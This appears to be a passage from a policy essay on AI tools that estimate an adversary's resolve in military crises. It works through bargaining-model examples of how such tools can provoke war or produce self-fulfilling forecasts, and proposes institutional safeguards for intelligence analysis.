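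Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, list deception among the reasons military data can be skewed, and warn that no system can remove all uncertainty about what an enemy will do. They also quote a Russian statement predicting that AI will do so. A tool should give more weight to indicators that are expensive to fake, such as a fuel contract with a large cancellation penalty, and seek confirmation from sources the adversary doesn't control.

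### When acting on the estimate makes it wrong

A government may make a correct estimate wrong by acting on it. Suppose the holder of a reef values it at 100, sees a 50 percent chance of keeping it and expects costs of 40. By Pape's formula, holding out is worth 10. The tool predicts that another 20 in costs would make the holder concede, because holding out would then be worth −10. The claimant sinks one of the holder's coastguard ships to impose those costs. If the sailors' deaths lead the holder to value the reef at 150, holding out is worth 75 − 60, or 15, and the holder is more determined than before.

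An estimate can also cause what it predicts. If a tool indicates that the holder is preparing to fight and the claimant responds by sending warships, the holder has a good reason to prepare. The analysts may then count the forecast as a success.

Faster targeting could make these effects larger. Shereshevsky's example compares a human-led process that finds a hundred lawful targets a year with an AI system that finds fifty a day. An estimate of how a government would react to the slower campaign may be useless for the faster one, which does more damage but could also give the government more to avenge.

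A tool should therefore give a separate estimate for each policy leaders are considering, including reducing the pressure. These estimates are hard to test because leaders choose only one policy and nobody sees what the others would have done.

### Would better tools on both sides prevent wars?

If wars begin because governments misjudge each other's resolve, better estimates should prevent some of them. In the reef example based on Fearon's model, the claimant offers the holder 0.3 of the catch if it thinks the holder is probably irresolute, and half if it doesn't. Offering half is safe, but the lower offer risks war because a resolved holder would fight rather than accept it.

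Suppose the chance that the holder is resolved is 40 percent. Without a tool, the claimant makes the low offer, and war follows 40 percent of the time. With a tool that correctly classifies each kind of holder 80 percent of the time, the claimant makes the low offer only when the tool classifies the holder as irresolute. War then follows only when the tool misclassifies a resolved holder, which happens 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 percent, of the time.

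If the chance is 60 percent instead, a claimant without a tool offers half and avoids war. With the tool, it makes the low offer whenever the holder looks irresolute, and war follows 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percent, of the time. The claimant still gains on average, expecting 0.54 of the catch instead of 0.5. A fairly accurate tool can therefore cause wars even when a cautious government uses it sensibly, because it makes gambling worthwhile.

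Two tools could also give conflicting estimates. If both governments agree on the odds of winning and each expects to lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the catch by fighting, they have 0.2 of the catch to bargain over. But if the holder's tool estimates the holder's chance of winning at 70 percent, and the claimant's tool estimates the claimant's at 60 percent, the holder will demand at least 0.6 of the catch and the claimant at least 0.5. Those demands add up to more than the whole catch, so no division satisfies both.

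Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, argues that AI will make leaders overconfident in nuclear crises, for example by persuading them that an enemy's forces are more vulnerable to a first strike than they are. Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together, which gives some reason to hope it could help rivals agree. But their participants had the same problems and information. Rival governments would have different models and different secrets, and each would have reason to distort the estimates from the other's tool. Nobody seems to have tested how two sides bargain when each has its own tool, so it is too early to expect these tools to make war less likely overall.

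### Safeguards

Analysts should record their own estimates before they see the tool's. Suppose the analysts' estimates average 50 percent and the tool's estimate is 20 percent. A leader who gives the two numbers equal weight gets 35 percent. If the analysts see the tool's estimate first and each moves halfway towards it, their average falls to 35 percent and the leader's result to 27.5 percent. The tool now has three quarters of the weight, although the leader meant to give it half, and the analysts appear to support its estimate. The experimental evidence for this safeguard is indirect. Participants in the aircraft experiments answered before they saw any advice, and most kept their answers, but no comparison group saw the advice first.

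The evidence for encouraging dissent is better. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) cites research in which genuine dissent improved the decisions of groups whose members held different information. American intelligence standards already provide for recording minority views, but that isn't enough if nobody sees them. Curlee writes that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, disputed claims about the country's weapons reached the public while the dissents stayed classified. She suggests that Congress require written reasons whenever a director withdraws or substantially revises an assessment, and that the dissents go to the intelligence committees too.

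Keeping analysts apart from a policy's advocates can make their work less useful to policymakers. Sherman Kent, the founder of modern American intelligence analysis, wanted analysts to keep their distance from policymakers to protect their objectivity. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, warned that policymakers would not read analysis that ignored their questions. The evidence that distance protects objectivity comes mainly from individual cases. In 1967, General Westmoreland, who was responsible for winning the war in Vietnam, reduced estimates of enemy strength over a CIA analyst's objections. The Communists' Tet Offensive exposed the error months later.

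With a decision aid, policymakers could choose the questions while a separate office controlled the data, the model and the wording. That office should not belong to the department running the war. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect whichever agency builds the system to gain influence over decisions, and the Defense Department has the most money to build one. The office's head would also need protection from dismissal, which the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council lacked in 2025.
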